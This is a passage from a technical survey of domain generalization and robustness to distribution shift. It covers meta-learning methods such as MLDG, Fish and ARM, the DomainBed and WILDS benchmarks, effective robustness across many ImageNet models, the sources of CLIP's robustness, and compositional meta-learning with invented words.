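Here α is the size of the inner step and β is the weight given to the check. With three hospitals, the model might train on A and B and be checked on C in one training step, then train on A and C and be checked on B in the next. Unlike MAML, MLDG includes F(θ), the loss before the inner step, because the finished model must work in the new domain without adapting.

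A first-order expansion shows what the objective rewards. For a small step,

G(θ − α∇F(θ)) ≈ G(θ) − α ∇F(θ)·∇G(θ)

so the whole objective is approximately

F(θ) + β G(θ) − αβ ∇F(θ)·∇G(θ)

The first two terms correspond to ordinary training on the pooled domains. The third lowers the objective when the two gradients point the same way, so that a step that reduces the loss on one group of domains also reduces it on the other.

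Suppose a network that distinguishes cows from camels has one weight for the animal's shape, one for grass and one for sand. In the first domain, only shape and grass help, and the gradient is (−2, −3, 0). In the second, only shape and sand help, and the gradient is (−2, 0, −3). Pooled training adds the two gradients to get (−4, −3, −3), so it strengthens all three weights. The dot product of the gradients is 4, all of it from shape. The extra term therefore favours weights at which the domains' gradients align on shape over weights that fit each domain through its own background.

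Li and colleagues tested MLDG on PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven categories and four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Pooled training averaged 67.2% and MLDG 70.0%. Setting the inner step to zero, which removes the gradient term, lowered MLDG's average to 67.9%, so most of the gain came from that term. The largest improvement was on sketches, from 53.1% to 59.0%.

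They also trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart, and tested them with pole lengths absent from training. MLDG kept the pole up for an average of 165 out of 200 time steps, compared with 97 for pooled training, whose results varied enormously between runs, and 134 for training on a single randomly chosen length. Pooling several different problems can evidently give worse results than learning one of them well.

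### Matching gradients directly

If agreement between gradients is what matters, a method can reward it without splitting the domains into two groups. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) does this by computing the inner product of the gradients for each pair of domains and subtracting the average from the ordinary loss. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes MLDG as conceptually similar to this method.

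Optimizing the product directly requires second derivatives, so Shi and colleagues built a faster approximation called Fish. It copies the weights, takes one ordinary gradient step on a batch from each domain in random order, and moves the original weights part of the way towards the result. This is Reptile's update, except that the steps use different domains instead of a single task, so it favours agreement between domains. In one test, Fish ran about ten times as fast as direct optimization.

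A small constructed example shows how pooled training can fail. One feature predicts the answer with 93% accuracy in every domain. Each domain also has its own feature that is 97% accurate there and useless elsewhere. A linear model trained on two pooled domains scored 97% on them and 57% on a third. Gradient matching and Fish both scored 93% on all three.

The next test used images of squares and ovals. Each training domain had its own pair of colours, one for each shape, and at test time colour no longer correlated with shape. Ordinary training had close to chance accuracy with up to 20 domains and reached 95% only with 40 or more. Fish passed 90% with 10 domains and came close to 100% with 20. Both methods learned the concept of shape given enough domains, but Fish needed far fewer.

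Shi and colleagues then ran Fish with batches that mixed the domains at random. With ten colour pairs, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, so the domain labels were essential. The labels mattered less on real images, where grouping batches by domain raised accuracy by about two points on PACS and on a collection of office and household objects, but did not improve it on a third dataset.

*Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2025) brings a version of gradient matching back into meta-learning. The method compares the gradient at the current weights with the gradient at slightly perturbed weights, so it rewards stability under small changes to the model.

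### Adapting to unlabelled data

MLDG and Fish both train one fixed model to work on every domain, but sometimes no fixed model can. One person's handwritten "2" may look exactly like another person's "a", and a classifier that sees only the character must get one of them wrong. A page of the same person's writing would show which character it is, even without labels.

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train models to use such a page. The method, ARM for short, draws a batch of K examples from a single training domain and lets an adaptation procedure h see the inputs only. The procedure produces adjusted weights

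θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K; φ)

where φ stands for whatever parameters h has of its own. The model then predicts the answers for the same batch with θ′, and the outer loop uses the true labels to improve both θ and φ. At test time the model adapts in the same way to a batch from the new domain, for which it has no labels.

Zhang and colleagues tried three forms of h. In the first, a second network summarizes each input as a list of numbers, and the model receives the average of these lists over the batch as an extra input. The second takes a gradient step on a loss that the outer loop has learned and that needs no labels. The third uses batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales activations by their mean and spread. Networks normally keep these statistics from training, but here the network recomputes them from the test batch. To prepare for this, it trains on batches that each come from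 a single domain.

Recomputing the averages also works on an ordinary network, so the third form can separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of being trained to adapt. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst test domain.

| Test domains | Ordinary training | Adaptation without practice | ARM with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting of new people | 80.1% / 62.9% | 81.1% / 66.9% | 85.7% / 72.6% |
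| Small photographs with new kinds of corruption | 69.8% / 49.6% | 79.4% / 62.5% | 80.9% / 71.1% |
| Harder photographs with new kinds of corruption | 41.4% / 19.3% | 42.8% / 23.9% | 44.9% / 27.7% |

On handwriting, most of the gain comes from practice. On the small photographs, adaptation alone produces nearly all of the improvement in average accuracy, but practice adds almost nine points in the worst domain. The models trained with batches of 50, but in two experiments where test images arrived one at a time, they came close to full accuracy within 10 images in one and 25 in the other.

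The method assumes that the inputs reveal something about the correct answers, so a batch of inputs does not help if p(x) and p(y | x) vary independently from domain to domain. A batch of Indiana X-rays would show how bright the scanner's images are, but probably not how loosely the local radiologists use the word "pneumonia".

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had developed dozens of algorithms for domain generalization and tested them on different networks with different tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, and compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, including PACS, wildlife photographs from several locations, and two sets of altered handwritten digits. The nine algorithms included MLDG and empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data.

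In each experiment, they hid one domain, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. Every algorithm got the same network, the same data augmentation and 20 random draws of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). They used three rules to pick the best of the 20 and repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

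No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Under the most common rule, ERM averaged 67.0%, MLDG 66.8% and the best method, CORAL, 67.2%. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of features across domains. ERM also outperformed the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison.

Progress on PACS came mainly from a larger pretrained network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. Li and colleagues' pooled baseline scored 67.2% in 2017, while DomainBed's pooled baseline (ERM), with these improvements, scored 85.7%. That difference of 18.5 points is much larger than the 2.8 points MLDG had once added. On the new network, MLDG scored 84.8%, slightly below ERM.

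Later results from the DomainBed project are similar. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists averages over six of the datasets: 70.9% for ERM, 71.0% for MLDG, 71.2% for ARM and 71.8% for CORAL. MLDG's lead of 0.1 points over ERM is far too small to be meaningful, since ERM's score on the wildlife photographs alone has an uncertainty of 1.8 points. With a smaller network, the paper reports MLDG well behind ERM, at 73.0% against 81.5% on PACS and 27.3% against 42.6% on the wildlife photographs. The presence of such a large gap with only one of the networks suggests that MLDG is sensitive to how it is set up.

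This is strong evidence against the claim that simulating shifts during training makes a model robust to new ones, at least for image networks that start from pretrained weights and train on only a few domains. It doesn't show that pooled training (ERM) has solved the problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether ERM is the best achievable or just as bad as the alternatives, and why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognize cartoons.

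### Choosing hyperparameters without the new domain

Each algorithm has settings, such as α and β in MLDG, that control how strongly it favours agreement between domains. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher tries several values and keeps whichever scores best on validation data held out from the same distribution as the test data, but in domain generalization no such data exist.

Without data from the unseen domain, researchers usually select models using held-out data from the training domains. In Shi and colleagues' linear example, this would pick the wrong model. The model that relied on each domain's own feature scored 97% on the training domains but 57% in the new domain, while the model that used the shared feature scored 93% on the training domains. Tuning on held-out training-domain data can also reject settings that make an algorithm ignore a shortcut, because they lower accuracy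 where the shortcut works.

The same thing happens in DomainBed's Colored MNIST, in which a network sorts handwritten digits into two classes. Colour predicts the class better than shape does within each of the three domains, but in one domain the relation between colour and class is reversed. Under the usual rule, ERM scored about 73% on each of the other two domains and 10% on the reversed one. DomainBed's three selection rules gave very different pictures of this dataset:

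| Data used to choose hyperparameters | ERM | MLDG | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.6% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.9% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 58.4% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain. It beats ERM by almost 12 points here, but only when the researcher can consult the test domain, which nobody can do in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow this access to show what is possible and do not regard it as a valid benchmark.

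Leaving out one training domain at a time most resembles meta-learning, because it treats the domains as samples from a larger population. But each trial model trains on one fewer domain. In Colored MNIST that leaves a single domain, so the model cannot learn that colour is unreliable.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. They also warn that many papers do not describe their rule, so some published gains may come from tuning on the test data. Better selection would not put MLDG far ahead of ERM. Even when the test domain was used to choose hyperparameters, MLDG averaged 69.1% over the seven datasets, compared with 68.9% for ERM. When hyperparameters are chosen by leaving out each training domain in turn, MLDG leads by 0.4 points, but almost all of that lead comes from Colored MNIST, where both methods do worse than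 guessing.

### Would more domains help?

Zhang and colleagues object that DomainBed's datasets have only three to six domains each. For a meta-learner, each domain is a single data point, and nobody would expect a model to generalize from three. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) also states that meta-learning performs well when there are very many domains.

WILDS tests models under distribution shift, using datasets whose domains range from 5 hospitals to 120,084 molecular scaffolds, the core structures chemists use to group molecules. Koh and colleagues included only shifts that clearly reduce performance. Avoiding artificial shifts was sensible, because a method that helps on a standard image benchmark can consistently do harm on satellite images. They found that existing methods for handling distribution shift did not close the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar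 domains.

Shi and colleagues ran Fish on six of the datasets. The table lists them by number of domains and gives scores on WILDS's recommended metrics, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Domains | ERM | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, accuracy | 5 hospitals | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group | 8 demographic groups | 56.0% | 72.8% |
| Wealth from satellite images, correlation | 23 countries | 0.78 | 0.80 |
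| Land use from satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 80 combinations of year and region | 32.8% | 34.6% |
| Animals in camera photographs, macro F1 | 324 cameras | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 7,676 reviewers | 53.8% | 53.3% |

(Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms, and gives every species equal weight.)

If the objection were right, Fish should have gained most at the bottom of the table, but the opposite happened. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Fish struggles to beat ERM when there are many domains and call this a common weakness of such methods. Their coloured-shapes example suggests one reason may be that, with enough domains, ERM also learns that only shape is reliable, which leaves little for a special method to improve.

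There are also reasons to discount the largest gains somewhat. On tissue slides, ERM's score varied by more than six points between runs. The comments dataset tests subpopulation shift rather than unseen groups, and simply giving rare groups more weight raised ERM's score there to 66.2%. Fish takes a batch from every domain in each round, which has much the same effect as this reweighting.

More domains seem to help ARM. In its handwriting experiment, which had 262 training domains, one per person, ARM gained 5.6 points over ERM. But two methods that learn features common to all domains, without adapting at test time, also gained 1.5 and 2.2 points on that data. The number of domains is therefore only part of the explanation.

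### Where adaptation pays off

Zhang and colleagues' second objection is that adaptation cannot help with most of the problems in DomainBed. A dog has the same label in a photograph and a cartoon, so knowing the style does not change the right answer. Adaptation should help when the right answer depends on the domain and the domain can be identified from the inputs.

The results on the six datasets fit this well. ARM clearly beat ERM only on Colored MNIST, where it scored 56.2% to ERM's 51.5%. In principle, the model can use a batch of digits to infer how colour and shape are related in the current domain, and adjust how it uses colour. Without that dataset, ARM's average would be about half a point below ERM's. On household and office objects, ARM trailed ERM by 1.7 points.

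This makes adaptation a partial remedy for concept shift. It also changes the problem, because the new domain is no longer entirely unseen once the model has processed 50 images from it. It is often realistic to assume that such images are available, since a hospital that installs a pneumonia model has plenty of X-rays, though few with reliable labels.

### Provenance shift

The pneumonia network had learned to link each hospital with its disease rate. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call a change in this relation between source and label "provenance shift". They extended DomainBed to study it in text. One of their three datasets consists of clinical notes from two sources, in which a model has to find mentions of drug abuse. The other two concern hate speech and deaths among hospital patients.

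In training, positive labels were four times as common in one source as in the other. In the main test, Tan and colleagues reversed the ratio but kept the overall share of positive labels the same. They ran 18 methods and scored each by its lowest accuracy on any group, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy under the reversed ratio |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.57 |
| Fish | 0.56 |
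| Marginal transfer learning | 0.56 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.59 |
| ERM, with examples from rare groups repeated | 0.64 |
| ERM, with examples from common groups discarded | 0.65 |

Of the methods compared, marginal transfer learning is the most similar to ARM, since it also bases its predictions on the distribution of inputs. Neither it nor Fish improved on ERM. Discarding data until source and label were no longer correlated worked best. Similarly, Zech and colleagues' network had performed better in Indiana when its training sources had equal disease rates.

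Tan and colleagues tracked ERM throughout training and found no point at which its accuracy under the reversed ratio approached its accuracy under the original one. Model selection therefore could not fix the problem here either, since even using the test data to choose when to stop training would still have produced a poor model.

The toolkit includes neither MLDG nor ARM, and its test sources are the same as its training sources, so it doesn't test how well a model would work at a third hospital. Balancing the data also requires knowing which variable causes the problem and having enough examples of every combination. With two sources, that is easy. With hundreds, many of them rare, discarding examples to balance the data may leave almost none, and Tan and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

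## Robustness measured across many trained models of different scale

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared training methods on the same network in DomainBed and found none that clearly beat ordinary training. Researchers can also look for robustness in existing models by testing hundreds of them, with different designs, sizes and training data, on both ordinary and shifted data. If some models hold up unusually well under the shift, researchers can then look for what those models have in common.

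### Separating robustness from accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Most conditions were synthetic alterations of the images, such as blur or added noise. Seven were natural shifts, which use unedited images from new sources. One, ImageNetV2, is a new test set that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Another, ObjectNet, shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from random angles.

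In a plot of the results, each model is a point, with its ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy under shift on the vertical axis. Models that do better on one usually do better on the other, so high accuracy under shift may only mean that a model is good in general. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a line β to the standard models, those trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above that line:

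ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is ordinary accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy under shift. The line is straight only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, such as the logit (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer).

In an invented example, the line for standard models predicts that the shift will halve the odds of a correct answer. A model with 75% ordinary accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which would fall to 1.5 to 1, so its predicted accuracy under the shift is 60%.

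| Invented model | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81.8% | 80% | −1.8 points |
| B | 75% | 60% | 68% | +8 points |

B has more effective robustness, but A is more accurate under the shift. If B were a version of A trained with some robustness method, that method would have lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 12 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy "relative robustness" and consider a method useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive. Some real methods fail this test. Models trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to pixels gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on neighbouring video frames, but for one standard type of network their relative robustness there averaged −8.5 points.

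### Most models fall on one line

On ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy predicted the standard models' shifted accuracy almost perfectly, and on ObjectNet it explained 95% of the variation. Newer network designs raised both accuracies, but they did not raise shifted accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted. Most robustness methods made little difference. Robustness to synthetic shifts was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness, the shifted accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, had a correlation of only 0.24 between corrupted images and ImageNetV2.

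The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, though the gains were small. A model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line on ImageNetV2 and similar test sets. In the best case, extra data cut the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A model trained on 300 million images from an internal Google collection was slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's images, and on fewer classes. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so more data of the same kind doesn't seem to make models more robust in this sense, at least at that scale.

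*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) extended the survey to more than 3,000 models and to other kinds of images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 1,060 models fell almost exactly on one line when tested on a later reproduction of the dataset. Models also fell on a line when tested on satellite images from later years. Nearest-neighbour methods and random forests fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Changing a model's settings, its training time or the amount of training data only moved it along the line.

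Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Each of two classes is a cloud of points around its own centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of the clouds by γ, and it also pushes the centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to whatever direction a given linear classifier relies on, so the push hardly affects it. This gives

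Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a transformation much like the logit. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy drops to about 82%. The slope α/γ depends only on the shift, so all linear classifiers fall on the same line. A model can leave the line if its training data contain information about the direction of the push, which pretraining on other data may supply.

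Pretraining changed the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy on some datasets but not others. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on satellite images did better overall than networks trained from scratch but stayed on the same line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may help with new camera positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly above.

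Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data had no clear linear relationship. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than random guessing, to 95%.

### CLIP leaves the line

CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, was the first to depart far from the line on ImageNet's natural shifts. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with short descriptions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. This use is called zero-shot because it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

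In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP on the seven natural distribution shifts from Taori and colleagues. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under these shifts by up to 75%.

Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet. Fitting a new last layer to ImageNet's training images raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and by 3.8 on ObjectNet. When adapted with only 16 labelled images per class, CLIP matched its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust.

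That result complicates the case for learning from a few examples, because a classifier can learn the peculiarities of the examples' source from even a small sample. The same adaptation might help if the examples came from the new setting instead.

### Tracing the gain to the data

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, captions in training, text descriptions at test time, and the loss function. They ruled out size because, in the earlier experiments, training on subsets of a dataset had changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

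To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. On most of the shifts, both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Neither changing the wording of the descriptions at test time nor training with similar loss functions on ImageNet explained CLIP's robustness.

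Changing the training images did affect robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This network had about the same effective robustness as a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions, and similar ImageNet accuracy (35.7% compared with 37.9%). Both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

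The experiments are good evidence that the variety of the images matters more than the captions, but these models were much less accurate than OpenAI's, which reached about 76% without adaptation. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes this limitation and treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

### Had CLIP already seen the shift?

A sketch is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many sketches. That may be why it does well on them, in which case the test involves little or no distribution shift for CLIP.

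Radford and colleagues checked for duplicates and found a median overlap of 2.2% between a test set and CLIP's training data. Removing the overlapping images rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But a model can learn what sketches look like without seeing the sketches in the test. On MNIST's handwritten digits, which were rare in the training data, CLIP scored 88%, less than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues warned that CLIP mostly sidesteps the problem of brittle generalization by training on data so large and varied that hardly anything falls outside it.

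Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing a whole domain from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions (sketches, paintings and other stylized pictures) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. At least 7.9% of these were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. An earlier study had found that CLIP still did well after near-duplicates of test images were removed from the same collection, but about 11 million renditions had remained.

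They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large sets of about 57 million images and tested them on cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. The drop was similar for every training set between 4 and 57 million images, so adding more natural images did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, though OpenAI's CLIP was trained on about seven times as many images as their largest set.

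This supports the view that scale brings robustness by covering more conditions. It gives weaker support to the view that scale produces concepts that carry over to new conditions. Some transfer did occur, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes, and models that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The model trained only on natural images also had the usual effective robustness on shifts between kinds of photographs, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Its training data may have covered those conditions too, but the experiment didn't test that.

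One response is to invent shifts that are unlikely to appear on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six synthetic distortions. One rebuilds a picture from tiles that are small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. These images were less similar to a large web collection than the blurred and noisy images of older tests were, and they separated models more clearly. They were difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, but the best vision models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds.

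Coverage can't easily explain that result, since the distortions were designed to be new. The result suggests that large-scale training produces some features that still work under unfamiliar changes. But the distortions are synthetic, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicts little about robustness to natural ones.

### When higher ordinary accuracy means less robustness

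Improving ordinary accuracy is not always a safe way to improve robustness, even though the accuracy line suggests it is. A shortcut can raise ordinary performance and lower performance under shift, as it did for the pneumonia network.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such trade-offs in the tissue slides. They repeatedly refitted the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, varying the random seed and training time. They also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. For a given network, accuracy at the new hospital rose with ordinary accuracy up to a point, then fell as ordinary accuracy continued to rise. Four of five other datasets also showed a trade-off to some extent.

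Earlier surveys could miss this downward trend because of the models they included. The trend disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and included only ordinarily trained models with the same training time. Different network designs may also learn similar features, so a survey of many designs can still cover a narrow range of behaviour. Where the trend holds, choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy would miss the most robust one.

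Besides shortcuts, noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the correlation, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

An average over shifted data can also hide how much a model depends on a spurious cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested text classifiers on data in which a cue about actors was absent, agreed with the correct label or contradicted it. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 75.9%, 87.0% and 57.4% in these three conditions, while invariant risk minimization scored 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%. Ordinary training has the higher average, 73.4% to 70.4%, even though its scores depend far more on the cue.

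### Language and multimodal models

For language models, the corresponding question is whether training loss predicts loss on other text and tasks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training. They found that a model's losses on two datasets x and y follow a curve of the form

L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

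where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses attainable with the given training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size had almost no effect on it, and even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different type of network, changed it only slightly.

A larger model has lower loss on both datasets, but it does no better on the new tasks than its loss on ordinary text would predict. This agrees with the image surveys, but the test is less direct because nobody can cleanly divide web text into familiar and shifted data. The researchers' own models were also small, with about 420 million weights. In contrast, Garg and colleagues' larger regression transformers were more robust than their smaller ones even at similar ordinary error, but these models received new tasks at every training step.

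*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites several recent benchmarks which found that vision-language models are still sensitive to image corruption. These benchmarks show that the problem persists in large models, but the drop in accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether scale has improved robustness by more than the gain in ordinary accuracy would predict.

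### Are scale and meta-learning rivals?

Meta-learning may still be relevant even if the training data matter most. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that large-scale training works partly because it is a form of meta-learning. In their view, neural networks have often lacked a skill because their training neither rewarded it nor let them practise it.

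A network that learns one task and then another often loses the first skill, because its objective during the second task does not penalize forgetting. A meta-learner can practise on many sequences of two tasks, each ending with a test on both. Its objective then penalizes forgetting directly, and it can learn how to retain what it needs. Few-shot episodes reward quick learning in the same way.

Irie and Lake think ordinary text provides similar episodes without anyone designing them. A language model predicts each word and then sees the correct one, much as Santoro and colleagues' network received each label one step late. An article may introduce an unfamiliar term and then use it in new combinations, which rewards the model for learning the term immediately. Textbooks contain worked solutions, which reward step-by-step reasoning. A topic may return after a long digression, which rewards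 the model for remembering it.

On this account, scale and meta-learning are compatible because a larger and more varied collection of text contains more episodes. The argument is plausible but mostly conceptual. It explains abilities that language models already have, and Irie and Lake do not measure how many episodes the text contains or what happens without them.

The meta-learning explanation also fits CLIP less well than language models. CLIP trains on separate images with captions, not on sequences in which earlier examples help with later ones. Radford and colleagues note that this training does not directly optimize few-shot performance, and that CLIP's accuracy drops when a classifier fitted to a few examples replaces the text descriptions. CLIP's robustness therefore seems to come from varied data, without much practice at learning new tasks.

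Implicit meta-learning does not remove the problem of distribution shift either. Irie and Lake acknowledge that a model that has learned to break one kind of problem into steps will probably not do so for a very different kind. They suggest that wider generalization may require larger models and more varied problems, and that explicit meta-learning episodes can supplement ordinary language-model training.

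Explicit meta-learning at that scale may have had little testing, at least in public. In *why don’t we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?*, the blogger lydianottingham (2025) looked through the meta-learning papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 and found mostly niche applications and theory. The blogger argues that meta-learning on a wide range of economically useful tasks could greatly reduce the amount of experience reinforcement learning needs, and guesses that AI companies are already working on this privately. The blogger doesn't expect it to help with tasks far outside the range used in training. An informal look at one conference is weak evidence that the approach has been neglected, and the post offers no results to show that it would work.

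Surveys of existing models can't show whether explicit meta-learning would add robustness at scale. Taori and colleagues' collection contained no methods designed specifically for domain generalization, so it provides little evidence of what such training could achieve. The matched comparisons of MAML and pretraining controlled for the network and the data, but used small models. Existing models also tend to differ in size, data and training procedure all at once, so Fang and colleagues had to train new ones to find the source of CLIP's robustness.

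Outsiders don't know what data many commercial models were trained on, so they can't tell whether a test involves a shift at all. A model that has seen millions of sketches may also score the same on a sketch test as one that learned a concept of shape from photographs alone. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare episodic and ordinary training in large models under matched conditions, and test the models on domains removed from the training data.

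## Experiments that train small networks on abstract rules

Matched comparisons are hard to run on large models but easy on small ones. A researcher who builds all the training data can decide exactly which combinations of familiar parts a network never sees, then test the network on those combinations. This tests systematic generalization, the ability to correctly handle new combinations of known parts. A new combination is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the rules stay the same, so a network that has learned the rules as abstract concepts should handle it.

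### The systematicity challenge

In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were a poor model of the human mind. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and they called this property systematicity. A system that manipulates symbols has it almost automatically, because it represents John, Mary and seeing with separate symbols that it can rearrange. A network can learn to respond correctly to the first sentence without representing John separately, so nothing guarantees that it will handle the second.

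Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but doubted that networks could explain why minds always do. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language that has only four sentences. A machine could use the language perfectly with a list of the four, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four and never just three. Robustness depends only on behaviour, so a network that reliably gets new combinations right is good enough, even if it doesn't explain why minds are systematic.

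### Learning invented words from examples

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, proposed that a standard network can become systematic if it practises. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), is a form of memory-based meta-learning. A transformer reads a set of study examples together with a query and writes out the answer. At test time its weights stay frozen. A shortened episode looks like this:

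```
STUDY EXAMPLES
dax                 →  RED
wif                 →  GREEN
lug                 →  BLUE
zup                 →  YELLOW
dax fep             →  RED RED RED
wif blicket dax     →  GREEN RED GREEN
dax kiki lug        →  BLUE RED

QUERIES
zup fep             →  ?
zup blicket lug     →  ?
lug kiki zup fep    →  ?
```

Four of the words name colours. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on its left and right. The first two answers are YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW and YELLOW BLUE YELLOW. A full set of study examples makes clear that "fep" applies before "kiki", so the third answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW BLUE. "Zup" appears only on its own in the study examples, so every query uses it in a new combination.

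In the next episode the words mean something else. "Dax" may now be blue, and "lug" may be a rule that takes the items on either side of it and outputs them in the order second, first, second, first, first. If "wif" is still green, "dax lug wif" becomes GREEN BLUE GREEN BLUE BLUE. A network that had memorized "dax is red" would usually be wrong, just as Santoro and colleagues' network gained nothing from memorizing labels that changed in every episode. The skill of working out what each word does and applying it to new neighbours does carry over.

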